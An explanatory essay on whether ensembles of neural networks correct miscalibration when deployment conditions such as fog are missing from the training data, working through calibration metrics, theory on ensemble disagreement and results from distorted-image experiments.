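# Do ensembles correct miscalibration when the training data miss deployment conditions?

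## Calibration, missing conditions, and what an ensemble is

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes, and most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. *Calibration* is how closely these probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a classifier is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Developers check calibration on data they have collected, which seldom include every circumstance in which people will use the model. A *missing condition* is a circumstance of use, such as fog or a new hospital scanner, that is absent or almost absent from the training data. Under missing conditions, accuracy often falls while confidence stays about the same.

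A popular remedy for miscalibration is an *ensemble*, several trained models whose predictions are averaged. Ensembles usually reduce miscalibration under *dataset shift* (any difference in distribution between the training data and the data met in use), but nothing guarantees they remove it. An ensemble's probabilities can be better than a single model's and still be wrong in a condition missing from the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles with several other methods on images, text and advertising data. Ensembles did best on most measures, but the quality of the probabilities fell for every method as the shift grew.

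### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, meaning the probability that the model attaches to its own answer. *Overconfidence* is stated confidence above the observed accuracy, and *underconfidence* is stated confidence below it. The definition applies to groups of predictions. A single answer given with 90% confidence turns out right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 90% was the wrong number. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, makes this point about uncertainty estimates in general.

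The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.12 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 12 percentage points on average. The value depends on how the bins are drawn and becomes unreliable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* A useless model can also have perfect calibration if it ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies.

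The *Brier score* closes that loophole, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. For $K$ classes it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities $p_k$ and the outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

averaged over the test inputs, with $y_k = 1$ for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*: on average, no other forecast scores better than the true probabilities. Some papers divide the sum by $K$, so comparing scores across papers takes some care. Ovadia and colleagues print the divided formula, for instance, but their scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, run up to about 0.9. The undivided score cannot exceed 2, so a divided one could not exceed 0.002, and the printed scores must be undivided.

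For models that predict a quantity, such as a distance or a temperature, the counterpart of calibration is *interval coverage*, the share of cases in which a predicted interval or set contains the true value. If intervals built to contain the true value 90% of the time do so only 70% of the time, they are overconfident.

### A classifier that has never seen fog

A hypothetical traffic-sign classifier outputs 90% confidence on every image. It is right on 90% of clear images but only 60% of foggy ones, because its developers had no foggy images. If 40% of the images it meets in use are foggy, its pooled accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, which is 12 points below its confidence. In a place where 80% of images are foggy, the same model's accuracy is 66% and the gap is 24 points.

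An engineer who learns of the 78% might lower all confidence to match it. The table gives the result.

| | Accuracy | Gap at 90% confidence | Gap at 78% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 90% | none | 12 points underconfident |
| Foggy images | 60% | 30 points overconfident | 18 points overconfident |
| Pooled, 40% fog | 78% | 12 points overconfident | none |
| Pooled, 80% fog | 66% | 24 points overconfident | 12 points overconfident |

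With 40% fog the ECE is now zero, but only because errors in different weather cancel out. The confidence is still wrong for every image. When the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured separately for each kind of weather and then averaged, it has grown from 12 points to 14.4. The correction also works for only this mix of weather, and in the foggier place the ECE is 12 points again.

The Brier score is less misleading here. In a simplified version that compares only the stated confidence with whether the answer was right, the original classifier scores 0.186 at 40% fog. Lowering every confidence to 78% improves the score to about 0.172. A classifier that output 90% on clear images and 60% in fog would score 0.150.

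The remaining 0.022 is *grouping loss*. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) split the excess of a score over the best attainable one into calibration loss and grouping loss. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that receive the same confidence. In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, but one subgroup might all have cancer while only 20% of another do. They found grouping loss in real vision and language networks, notably under dataset shift. Their estimator divides the inputs that share a score into regions and compares the observed frequencies. This requires labelled examples from each region, so the estimator can't detect grouping loss due to fog without labelled foggy images.

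### How the data can fall short

A training set with no fog images has one of several defects that people tend to lump together, although the remedies differ. Another defect is *too few data* from the right conditions, as when developers collect only a few dozen images of fog. A model fitted to so small a sample depends heavily on which images happened to be in it. Kläs notes that more images of the same sort reduce this variance.

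The other defects are shifts in the strict sense. A common way to sort them is to write the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and ask which factor changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this split, then looks for subgroups on which a model's performance drops sharply, since an overall average may hide them. The split is too coarse for missing conditions, because $p(x)$ can change when familiar inputs become more common or when new kinds of input appear.

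Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish three possible causes of a drop in accuracy. In one example, a model trained on census records from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. Part of such a drop may come from a *changed mix of known conditions*, if Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model already found hard in West Virginia. Refitting the model with more weight on those people in the old data can then help. Another part may come from a *changed relation between input and label*, where people with the same recorded characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland. Correcting this requires fresh labels from Maryland or additional characteristics that account for the difference. A third part may come from a *missing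 condition*, where some groups are rare or absent in the West Virginia data. Reweighting fails there because it can't supply the missing examples, and Cai and colleagues suggest surveying those groups.

To find out which inputs two places share, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the place from the input. They count an input as shared if the classifier cannot predict its place confidently. The difference between rare and missing inputs is therefore a matter of degree, and they concede that the way a drop is divided between the two can be somewhat arbitrary. Their diagnosis also needs some labelled data from the new place, so it can explain a failure afterwards but cannot be used to anticipate a condition that nobody has yet recorded.

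Traffic signs also illustrate these defects. Kläs gives the example of a recogniser built on German signs and then used on American roads, which are outside its intended scope. American signs that do not exist in Germany are a missing condition. He also mentions that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017. If a sign's meaning changes but its appearance does not, the relation between input and label has changed, and even a model that has perfectly memorised the old images will give the wrong answer.

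### The deep-ensemble recipe

A *deep ensemble* consists of several neural networks, its *members*, trained independently on the same data from different random starting points. The standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016).

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability for each class, and train it with a proper scoring rule as the loss. The ordinary cross-entropy loss already is one.
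2. Set up $M$ copies with different random initial weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order.
4. Optionally, add *adversarial* examples, which are training inputs nudged slightly in the direction that most increases the loss.
5. For a new input, average the members' probabilities with equal weights: $p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$.

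For numerical predictions, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The second term is one form of *disagreement*, the spread of the members' predictions on one input. Users often read disagreement as a sign that the ensemble is uncertain about that input.

The third step, training every member on the full training set, departs from older practice. Many ensembles of decision trees give each member a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with neural networks and got worse results, so they used all the data for every member. If the training set contains no fog, then no member has been trained on fog, and the members differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training images. Averaging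 lowers confidence where these differences lead to different predictions, but the method doesn't ensure that they do so in fog.

In their own experiments on ordinary ImageNet test images, without deliberate shift, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. The undivided Brier score fell from 0.317 to 0.280 and then to 0.275, so five networks gave most of the improvement. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles spread their probability more evenly over the ten digits, as they should when no digit is correct. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so members can still agree on a new kind of input if it resembles something in their training data.

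Ensembles often improve calibration under shift, but not always. Ovadia and colleagues applied many types and strengths of distortion to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The upper quartile of the ECE across the distorted sets was 0.288 for a single network and 0.110 for an ensemble of ten, so a quarter of the sets still had an ECE of 0.110 or more with the ensemble. On their advertising data, where they randomly replaced a growing share of the category values, the ensemble did not improve the upper quartile (0.141, against 0.135 for a single network), though its Brier score was slightly better. Roschewitz and colleagues found ensembles better calibrated than single models across eight image tasks with real changes of place, equipment or population. They made the comparison partly because earlier papers disagreed, some reporting that an ensemble need not be better calibrated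 than its members.

### Temperature scaling, and methods that leave the model alone

The main alternative to an ensemble is *recalibration*, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities with labelled data held out from training, the *calibration set*. The method most people use is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues made popular. A classifier first produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one positive number $T$ before that step:

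$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 87% at $T = 1$ and 67% at $T = 2$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Minimising the cross-entropy on the calibration set gives $T$ and takes a fraction of a second.

Guo and colleagues needed such a correction because they had found that large networks were overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. They explicitly assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

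The fog example violates that assumption. On a calibration set of clear images, the classifier's 90% confidence already matches its accuracy, so fitting $T$ changes nothing and the classifier remains overconfident by 30 points in fog. If 40% of the calibration images were foggy, fitting $T$ would lower confidence on all images to about 78%, as shown in the last column of the table. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the model makes no errors on the calibration set and fitting $T$ pushes its confidence towards 100%. This can happen by chance when the calibration set is small, and presumably also when it contains only easy conditions.

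*Outside-model methods* estimate a finished model's uncertainty without changing the model. An *uncertainty wrapper* groups inputs by observable conditions and gives each group an upper bound on the error rate. *Conformal prediction* returns a set or interval built to contain the true value at a chosen rate. According to Kläs, estimating uncertainty separately can make use of information that training may discard. For example, low image resolution does not help a model recognise an object, but it is a good clue that the answer may be wrong.

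## What averaging models can and cannot change, in theory

Suppose that $M$ models predict a quantity whose true value is $y$. Member $m$ predicts $f_m$, and the ensemble predicts their average, $\bar f$. Each member's error consists of its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's distance from the truth:

$$f_m - y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(f_m - \bar f)(\bar f - y)$. The cross terms add up to zero over the members, because deviations from an average always do. This leaves

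$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m - \bar f)^2.$$

The members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance of the members' predictions. Because variance is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the members' average.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make different mistakes. The two invented ensembles below predict a quantity whose true value is 10. The spread is the standard deviation of the members' predictions.

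| Members' predictions | Mean | Spread | Ensemble's error | Members' average squared error | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 5.2, 4.8, 5.1, 4.9 | 5 | 0.14 | 5 | 25.02 | 25 |
| 2, 8, 5, 11, 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 4 | 26 | 16 |

The members that agree closely are all wrong by about 5, so averaging them barely reduces the error. Averaging the scattered members reduces the squared error from 26 to 16. In both cases, averaging removes the disagreement between members and leaves the error they share.

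Users of these ensembles see the predictions but not the true value, which is 10. An interval of two spreads on either side of the mean runs from 4.7 to 5.3 for the first ensemble and misses the true value by a wide margin. The second ensemble's interval runs from −0.3 to 12.3 and contains it. A deep ensemble would also add the variance that each member predicts, but the members learned to predict it from the same training data.

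Adding members doesn't reduce the shared error either. If the members are trained independently by the same procedure, with average prediction $\mu$ and variance $v$ at some input, an ensemble of $M$ members has expected squared error $(\mu - y)^2 + v/M$ there. Going from five members to fifty divides $v/M$ by ten but doesn't change $(\mu - y)^2$. We have no particular reason to expect $(\mu - y)^2$ to be small in conditions missing from the training data.

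### The same identity for class probabilities

The derivation carries over to classifiers if one applies it to each class in turn, with $p_k$ as the prediction and $y_k$ as the true value. Adding up the classes gives

$$\text{average member Brier score} - \text{ensemble Brier score} = \sum_{k}\operatorname{Var}(p_k),$$

where the variance is over the members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give this identity but print the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the variance negative.

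For example, an ensemble might average the predictions of two members on a two-class problem. One member gives the true class a probability of 90% and the other gives it 50%. Their Brier scores, summed over the two classes, are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. The ensemble gives the true class 70% and scores 0.18. The difference, 0.08, is the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, summed over the two classes.

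The identity holds for every input, foggy or clear, and every label, so its guarantee still applies under dataset shift. The guarantee is modest because it only compares the ensemble with its average member. The best member may still score better, and the identity doesn't limit how bad the ensemble's score can be.

Abe and colleagues use the same variance to split up an ensemble's uncertainty, which they measure as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. This measure is zero when one class gets all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus their variance. In the example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34, and the ensemble's is 0.42. The members' disagreement therefore improves the Brier score by 0.08 and raises the stated uncertainty by the same amount. Whether the higher uncertainty is more accurate depends on how overconfident the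 members were.

### Why averaging calibrated members can spoil their calibration

An ensemble's confidence is the largest of its averaged probabilities. If $k^*$ is the class that gets it, no member gives $k^*$ more probability than it gives its own top class, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(k^*) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max_k\, p_m(k).$$

The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed its members' average confidence, and it is lower only when the members' top classes differ. If two members give "stop" 90% and 70%, the ensemble gives it 80%, which equals their average confidence. If one member instead gives "stop" 80% and "give way" 20%, while the other gives them 30% and 70%, their average confidence is 75%, but the ensemble's is only 55%.

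Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, apply this inequality to calibrated members, meaning that each member's average confidence over a whole test set equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most the members' average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, which is usually the reason for building one, its average confidence must be lower than its accuracy. For example, if the members are 80% confident and 80% accurate, an ensemble that is right 84% of the time is underconfident by at least 4 percentage points.

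This proof applies only to averages over a whole test set, and it depends on the gain in accuracy. To extend it to each confidence level separately, Wu and Gales have to assume that the members and the ensemble sort the inputs into the same confidence groups, which is generally false. They acknowledge that there is still no general theoretical answer, but they leave out these qualifications when they conclude that the ensemble is underconfident. The result also depends on the definition of calibration. If calibration requires only that the average predicted probability of each class match that class's frequency in the test set, then averaging calibrated members always gives a calibrated ensemble.

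They also use an artificial simulation to show where the underconfidence comes from. It randomly draws true probabilities over four classes for each of a million inputs. Each of ten ensemble members then sorts the inputs into random pairs and gives both inputs in a pair the average of their true probabilities. Every member is perfectly calibrated, but each uses different pairs. If an input's true probability for some class is 85%, its partners' probabilities for that class average 25%, so the ensemble's prediction comes out near 55%, far below the true value. Each member's confidence is appropriate for the little information it uses, but the ensemble average combines more information without becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100 photographs, real networks that they had calibrated individually also formed underconfident ensembles.

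Under shift, the same fall in confidence can reduce overconfidence. An ensemble's overconfidence equals its members' average overconfidence, minus the fall in confidence, minus the gain in accuracy. The fog classifier had 90% confidence and 60% accuracy on foggy images, a gap of 30 points. Suppose an ensemble of several such networks has 66% confidence and 66% accuracy in fog. The 24-point fall in confidence and 6-point gain in accuracy close the gap. If the networks mostly make the same mistakes, the ensemble might instead have 85% confidence and 61% accuracy, and still be overconfident by 24 points. On clear images, where each network was calibrated, the ensemble might have 88% confidence and 92% accuracy, making it slightly underconfident.

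Exact correction in fog would require the fall in confidence and the gain in accuracy to add up to 30 points. The fall depends on how often the members choose different classes on foggy images, while the 30-point gap depends on the true classes of the foggy signs. Training cannot match the fall to the gap without foggy images.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Even a cleverer method than plain averaging cannot guarantee a correction of the right size without further information. Suppose thick fog blurs the first digit of speed-limit signs, so that a 30 looks like an 80. In world A, fog gathers mostly in towns, and 90% of the blurred signs are 30s. In world B, it gathers more often on open roads, and only 60% are 30s.

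1. The two worlds agree in every condition that the developers sampled. Clear images and their labels have the same distribution in both.
2. The method uses only data from the sampled conditions, along with design choices and random numbers that don't depend on which world it is in. Any given training set or calibration set is therefore equally likely in both worlds.
3. The same data and the same random numbers produce the same model. On a blurred sign, this model gives "30" the same probability $c$ in both worlds.
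4. The answer "30" is right for 90% of blurred signs in world A and for 60% in world B.
5. So $c$ can be right in at most one of the worlds. Whatever its value, it is wrong by at least 15 points in one of them, and $c = 75\%$ is wrong by 15 points in both.

These steps do not depend on the number of networks. An ensemble of a thousand members is still a procedure that turns data and random numbers into probabilities, and so is an ensemble with temperature scaling on clear images. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about agents that learn from rewards. If an agent has only received zero reward, neither an ensemble nor *bootstrapping*, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, will make it predict a positive reward.

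The argument concerns only what an ensemble can guarantee. An ensemble may still come closer than a single network to the true probability in whichever world is real, and experiments can measure how often it does. Stating 75% is also rational for someone who finds the two worlds equally likely, and she should bet at those odds. But if she keeps a record, she will find that her 75% was off by 15 points.

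### Assumptions and information that separate the worlds

If probabilities change gradually, developers can rule out one of the two worlds as contrived, but only close to the conditions they have sampled. Suppose they have sampled mist down to a visibility of 100 metres, where "30" is right 90% of the time, and that this figure changes by at most 5 points for every 10 metres of lost visibility. At 80 metres it must lie between 80% and 100%, which rules out world B. The range widens as visibility falls, and at 40 metres it runs from 60% to 100%, so both worlds are possible again. The 5-point limit is also an assumption about fog. Developers can check it only between clear air and mist, where the two worlds produce the same data.

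Physical knowledge can help more. Optics describes well how fog scatters light, so developers can render foggy versions of their clear images and keep the labels. A model trained on these images has some information about fog, so the second premise no longer holds. How much this helps depends on what the physics covers. Here, a good simulation would show that 30 and 80 become hard to tell apart, which should lower the confidence of a network that had been sure of one or the other. Developers would still need weather records and a road map to learn whether fog gathers in towns or on open roads, which is the difference between the two worlds and which the simulation wouldn't show.

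*Unlabelled inputs* from deployment are often easy to collect. They show that there is fog and how common it is, and they distinguish two worlds whose foggy images look different. But in worlds A and B the blurred signs look the same and only the labels differ, so any number of unlabelled images added to the data in the second premise would be equally likely in both worlds. Methods that rely on such inputs, such as weighted conformal prediction, have to assume that the relation between input and label stays the same.

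The remaining reply is to ask for less than an exact probability. A method that returns the set of all possible signs includes the right one in every world, so it is possible to guarantee that a set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time, even in a condition that nobody has sampled. The set of all signs is useless to a driver, but knowledge about the signs can narrow it. If we know that blurred signs are always 30s or 80s, the set needs only those two. We can also say that "30" is right at least 60% of the time, which is true in both world A and world B. Such statements are less precise than an exact probability because they have to allow for every world that the available knowledge doesn't rule out.

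### What decides how far the members disagree

Disagreement among ensemble members can warn users of a missing condition only if the members disagree where their shared error is large. In linear regression, they may not disagree at all. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that if all members minimise the same strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point, they end up identical wherever they started. They then agree on every input, however far it is from the training data.

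The loss of a neural network has many low points, so the starting weights do matter. The theory is clearest for networks whose layers are infinitely wide. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, build on a known result for such networks when the loss is the squared error. Before training, each member is a random function $f_0$. After training on inputs $X$ with labels $Y$, its output at a new input $x$ is

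$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(Y - f_0(X)\bigr).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. At infinite width, the kernel depends only on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights. The formula adds a correction to the initial function so that it fits the training labels. The correction changes the output at a new input to the extent that the kernel links that input to the training inputs.

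If one collects the terms that contain $Y$, the result is $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$, which is the same for every member. All the disagreement comes from the rest,

$$f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X),$$

and the labels don't appear in it. One could replace every label in the training set, and the members would disagree exactly as much as before.

Suppose there is a single training input, with label 5, and the kernel carries 90% of the correction there over to a new input. Suppose also that the initial outputs at the two inputs average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The members then predict 4.5 on average at the new input, with a spread of $\sqrt{1 + 0.9^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.44$. This spread does not depend on the true value at the new input, so it is the same whether that value is 4.5 or 50. If the kernel carried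 nothing over and the initial outputs were uncorrelated, the spread would be 1. So members agree closely on foggy images if the architecture treats these as similar to clear ones, whether or not fog changes the right answer.

Real networks have finite width, so their kernel varies with the random starting weights. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) explains that this variation also affects the spread of the ensemble's predictions. But it still comes from differences in starting weights, and every member has the same training data.

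In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study regression models with a hidden layer of random, fixed features, where training adjusts only the output weights. Each ensemble member has more features than there are training examples, so it can fit every example exactly. They prove that an infinite ensemble of such members gives the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble is very likely to come close to a single model with the same total number of parameters.

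This means that $\mu$, the average prediction in the formula for larger ensembles, is what an infinitely wide model would predict. The members' variance is the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that model's. Disagreement therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. When members agree on a foggy image, we may infer that a larger model trained on the same data would give much the same answer, but it too would have been trained without foggy images.

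The equivalence is exact only without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and approximate when the penalty is small. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models don't fully explain neural networks. Their neural networks showed a similar but less pronounced pattern on Californian house prices. Abe and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same pattern in image classifiers.

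### Building in disagreement

If random starting weights don't produce enough disagreement, one can add more. Osband and colleagues give each member a *randomised prior function*, a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks, and training adjusts only the first to make the sum fit the data. Near the training data, the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one, and the members agree. Elsewhere, the members can differ because training doesn't force the networks to cancel.

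The method has an exact justification for linear models with normally distributed noise. If one also adds fresh noise to each member's training labels and penalises large weights by the right amount, every member is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible models given the data and prior beliefs. Osband and colleagues present this linear result as a check on the method and do not claim the same result for neural networks.

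They illustrate the difference with eleven points on a line, all with the value zero except the rightmost. In a plain ensemble of small networks, the members fit the points and almost never disagree anywhere. With bootstrapping, the members disagree to the right of the data, because some resamples leave out the one nonzero point. To the left they still agree on zero, because every resample contains only zeros there. Adding prior functions makes the members disagree on that side too.

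Most of their experiments concern exploration, where an agent has to find rewards it has never seen. In one, the agent moves down a grid of $N$ rows and receives a small penalty for nearly every step to the right, but a reward of 1 if it goes right all the way. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts to find this reward. Among ensembles of 20 networks, only those with prior functions could solve large grids (they tested up to $N = 60$), and the number of attempts they needed grew roughly as $N^3$. In a task where the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it, only the version with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

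These successes do not show that an ensemble will be calibrated in a condition missing from its training data. An exploring agent benefits from any disagreement large enough to send it somewhere new, where it collects data that correct its mistakes. A traffic-sign classifier gets no such correction. The amount of disagreement also depends on the scale of the prior functions, which the developer chooses. In the pole task, agents with too small a scale settled on doing nothing, and those with a large scale took longer to learn. Osband and colleagues could compare scales because they could see the rewards, but choosing the scale that gives the right confidence in fog would require labelled foggy images.

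He and colleagues justify a similar idea more rigorously for wide networks. A standard deep ensemble is not a sample from any Bayesian posterior, even at infinite width, because the random initial functions vary less than the kernel requires. Adding a suitable random function to each member restores the missing variance, which makes the ensemble a sample from a posterior. They prove that the predictions then become more conservative than those of a standard deep ensemble, and they report better results on several kinds of unfamiliar data. Still, the prior comes from the architecture, so both the prior and the posterior would be the same in worlds A and B.

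Dwaracherla and colleagues tested how prior functions affect the probabilities themselves, and they distinguished marginal from joint predictions. A *marginal* prediction gives the probabilities for one input. A *joint* prediction gives the probabilities for the answers to several inputs together. Someone who finds worlds A and B equally likely gives each blurred sign a 75% chance of being a 30. If she treated ten signs as independent, she would put the chance that all ten are 30s at $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. The right figure is the average of $0.9^{10}$ and $0.6^{10}$, or about 18%, because all ten signs come from the same world. Good joint predictions account for the tendency of mistakes in fog to occur together.

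On artificial classification problems with 100 input dimensions, every ensemble's marginal predictions were indistinguishable from a single network's. Their joint predictions did differ, and prior functions improved them considerably. On CIFAR-10, with training sets of 10 to 50,000 images, ensembles of 100 networks made somewhat better marginal predictions than a single network, and these were about equally good with or without prior functions. The joint predictions were again much better with prior functions.

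The calibration of single answers depends on marginal predictions, so these results give little reason to expect prior functions to correct it. The results don't settle the question for deployment conditions missing from the training data, because the training and test inputs came from the same distribution. When Dwaracherla and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the training images in five of the ten classes, prior functions hardly helped even with joint predictions. They suspect the random networks they used as priors were ineffective in that setting.

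## Experiments in which test images are distorted step by step

Theory does not determine how close an ensemble's probabilities are to the right ones in conditions missing from its training data, but researchers can measure this by creating such conditions. They train networks on ordinary photographs, then blur the test photographs, add noise or overlay artificial fog, increasing the distortion slightly at each step. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels still apply and researchers can compare confidence with accuracy at every step.

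### Seven methods and eighty distorted test sets

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths to the test images, which gave 80 distorted test sets for each collection. They compared seven methods:

- a single network, left as it is;
- the same network with temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images;
- *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network for each prediction and averages many such predictions;
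- *variational inference*, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions of networks drawn from these ranges;
- cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference, which treat only the last layer this way (two methods);
- a deep ensemble of ten networks.

The table gives the ECE for five of the methods, together with results on advertising data. For each method, a quarter of the distorted sets had an ECE at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one at or above the upper quartile. Calibration worsened as the distortion grew stronger, so the lower quartile mostly reflects mild distortion and the upper quartile strong distortion, although some types of distortion are harder than others.

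| ECE | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Variational inference | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.187 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | – | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | – | 0.053 |
| Advertising, lower quartile | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.254 | 0.044 |
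| Advertising, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.254 | 0.141 |

Under mild distortion, the ensemble had no advantage over methods that need less compute, and on CIFAR-10 temperature scaling, dropout and variational inference all had a lower ECE. Under strong distortion, the ensemble did much better than any of them. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of its ECE was two thirds lower than a single network's, whereas temperature scaling lowered it by only about a fifth. A temperature fitted on undistorted images corrects only the overconfidence on those images, and strong distortion makes the network more overconfident.

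Predictions can have a low ECE and still not be useful. The upper quartile of the ensemble's Brier score on ImageNet was 0.835, and a model that gave all 1,000 classes the same probability would score 0.999. The ensemble's predictions for the worst images carried little information, but its confidence had fallen nearly as far as its accuracy.

Ovadia and colleagues blurred images and varied the number of networks in the ensemble. Scores kept improving up to 50 networks, but five gave most of the benefit, with diminishing returns after that.

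Quartiles mix distortion types and strengths, so they don't give the error at any one strength. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports the error for the strongest distortions of CIFAR-10, using ensembles of four networks. On undistorted images, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.007, against 0.034 for a single network. Under the strongest distortion, the ensemble's ECE rose to 0.206 and the single network's to 0.323. If all of this error was overconfidence, the single network was about 88% confident and 56% accurate, and the ensemble was about 78% confident and 57.5% accurate. On that assumption, averaging lowered confidence by about 10 points and raised accuracy by about 2, but confidence would have had to fall by another 21 points to match accuracy. The ensemble's nearly perfect calibration on undistorted images did not indicate that this gap would appear.

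### Digits, advertisements and text

The ensemble did not always do best. Ovadia and colleagues rotated test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or moved them sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier scores under strong shift, because it was less confident overall and made fewer confident mistakes. This success did not carry over to larger tasks. They found it hard to train on ImageNet and on text, and on the advertising data it performed poorly even with little shift.

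The advertising data contain 37 million records, each with 13 numbers and 26 category values, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks on an advertisement. As Ovadia and colleagues replaced more of the category values at random, the ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% had been replaced, after which dropout did better. Both the Brier score and the ECE were worse with temperature scaling than without it. This can happen if a network is slightly underconfident on the undistorted data, because fitting $T$ then raises its confidence everywhere, including where it is already too high.

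For text, they trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and tested them on posts about ten other topics. No answer could be right for the new posts, so a good method should spread its probability more evenly over the known topics. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new topics than about the familiar ones, while temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty. They also mixed familiar posts with the new ones, or with text from an unrelated collection, and compared confidence with accuracy on the mixture. The ensemble clearly did best there too, because its confident answers were right more often than those of the other methods.

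### How often a set of answers contains the right one

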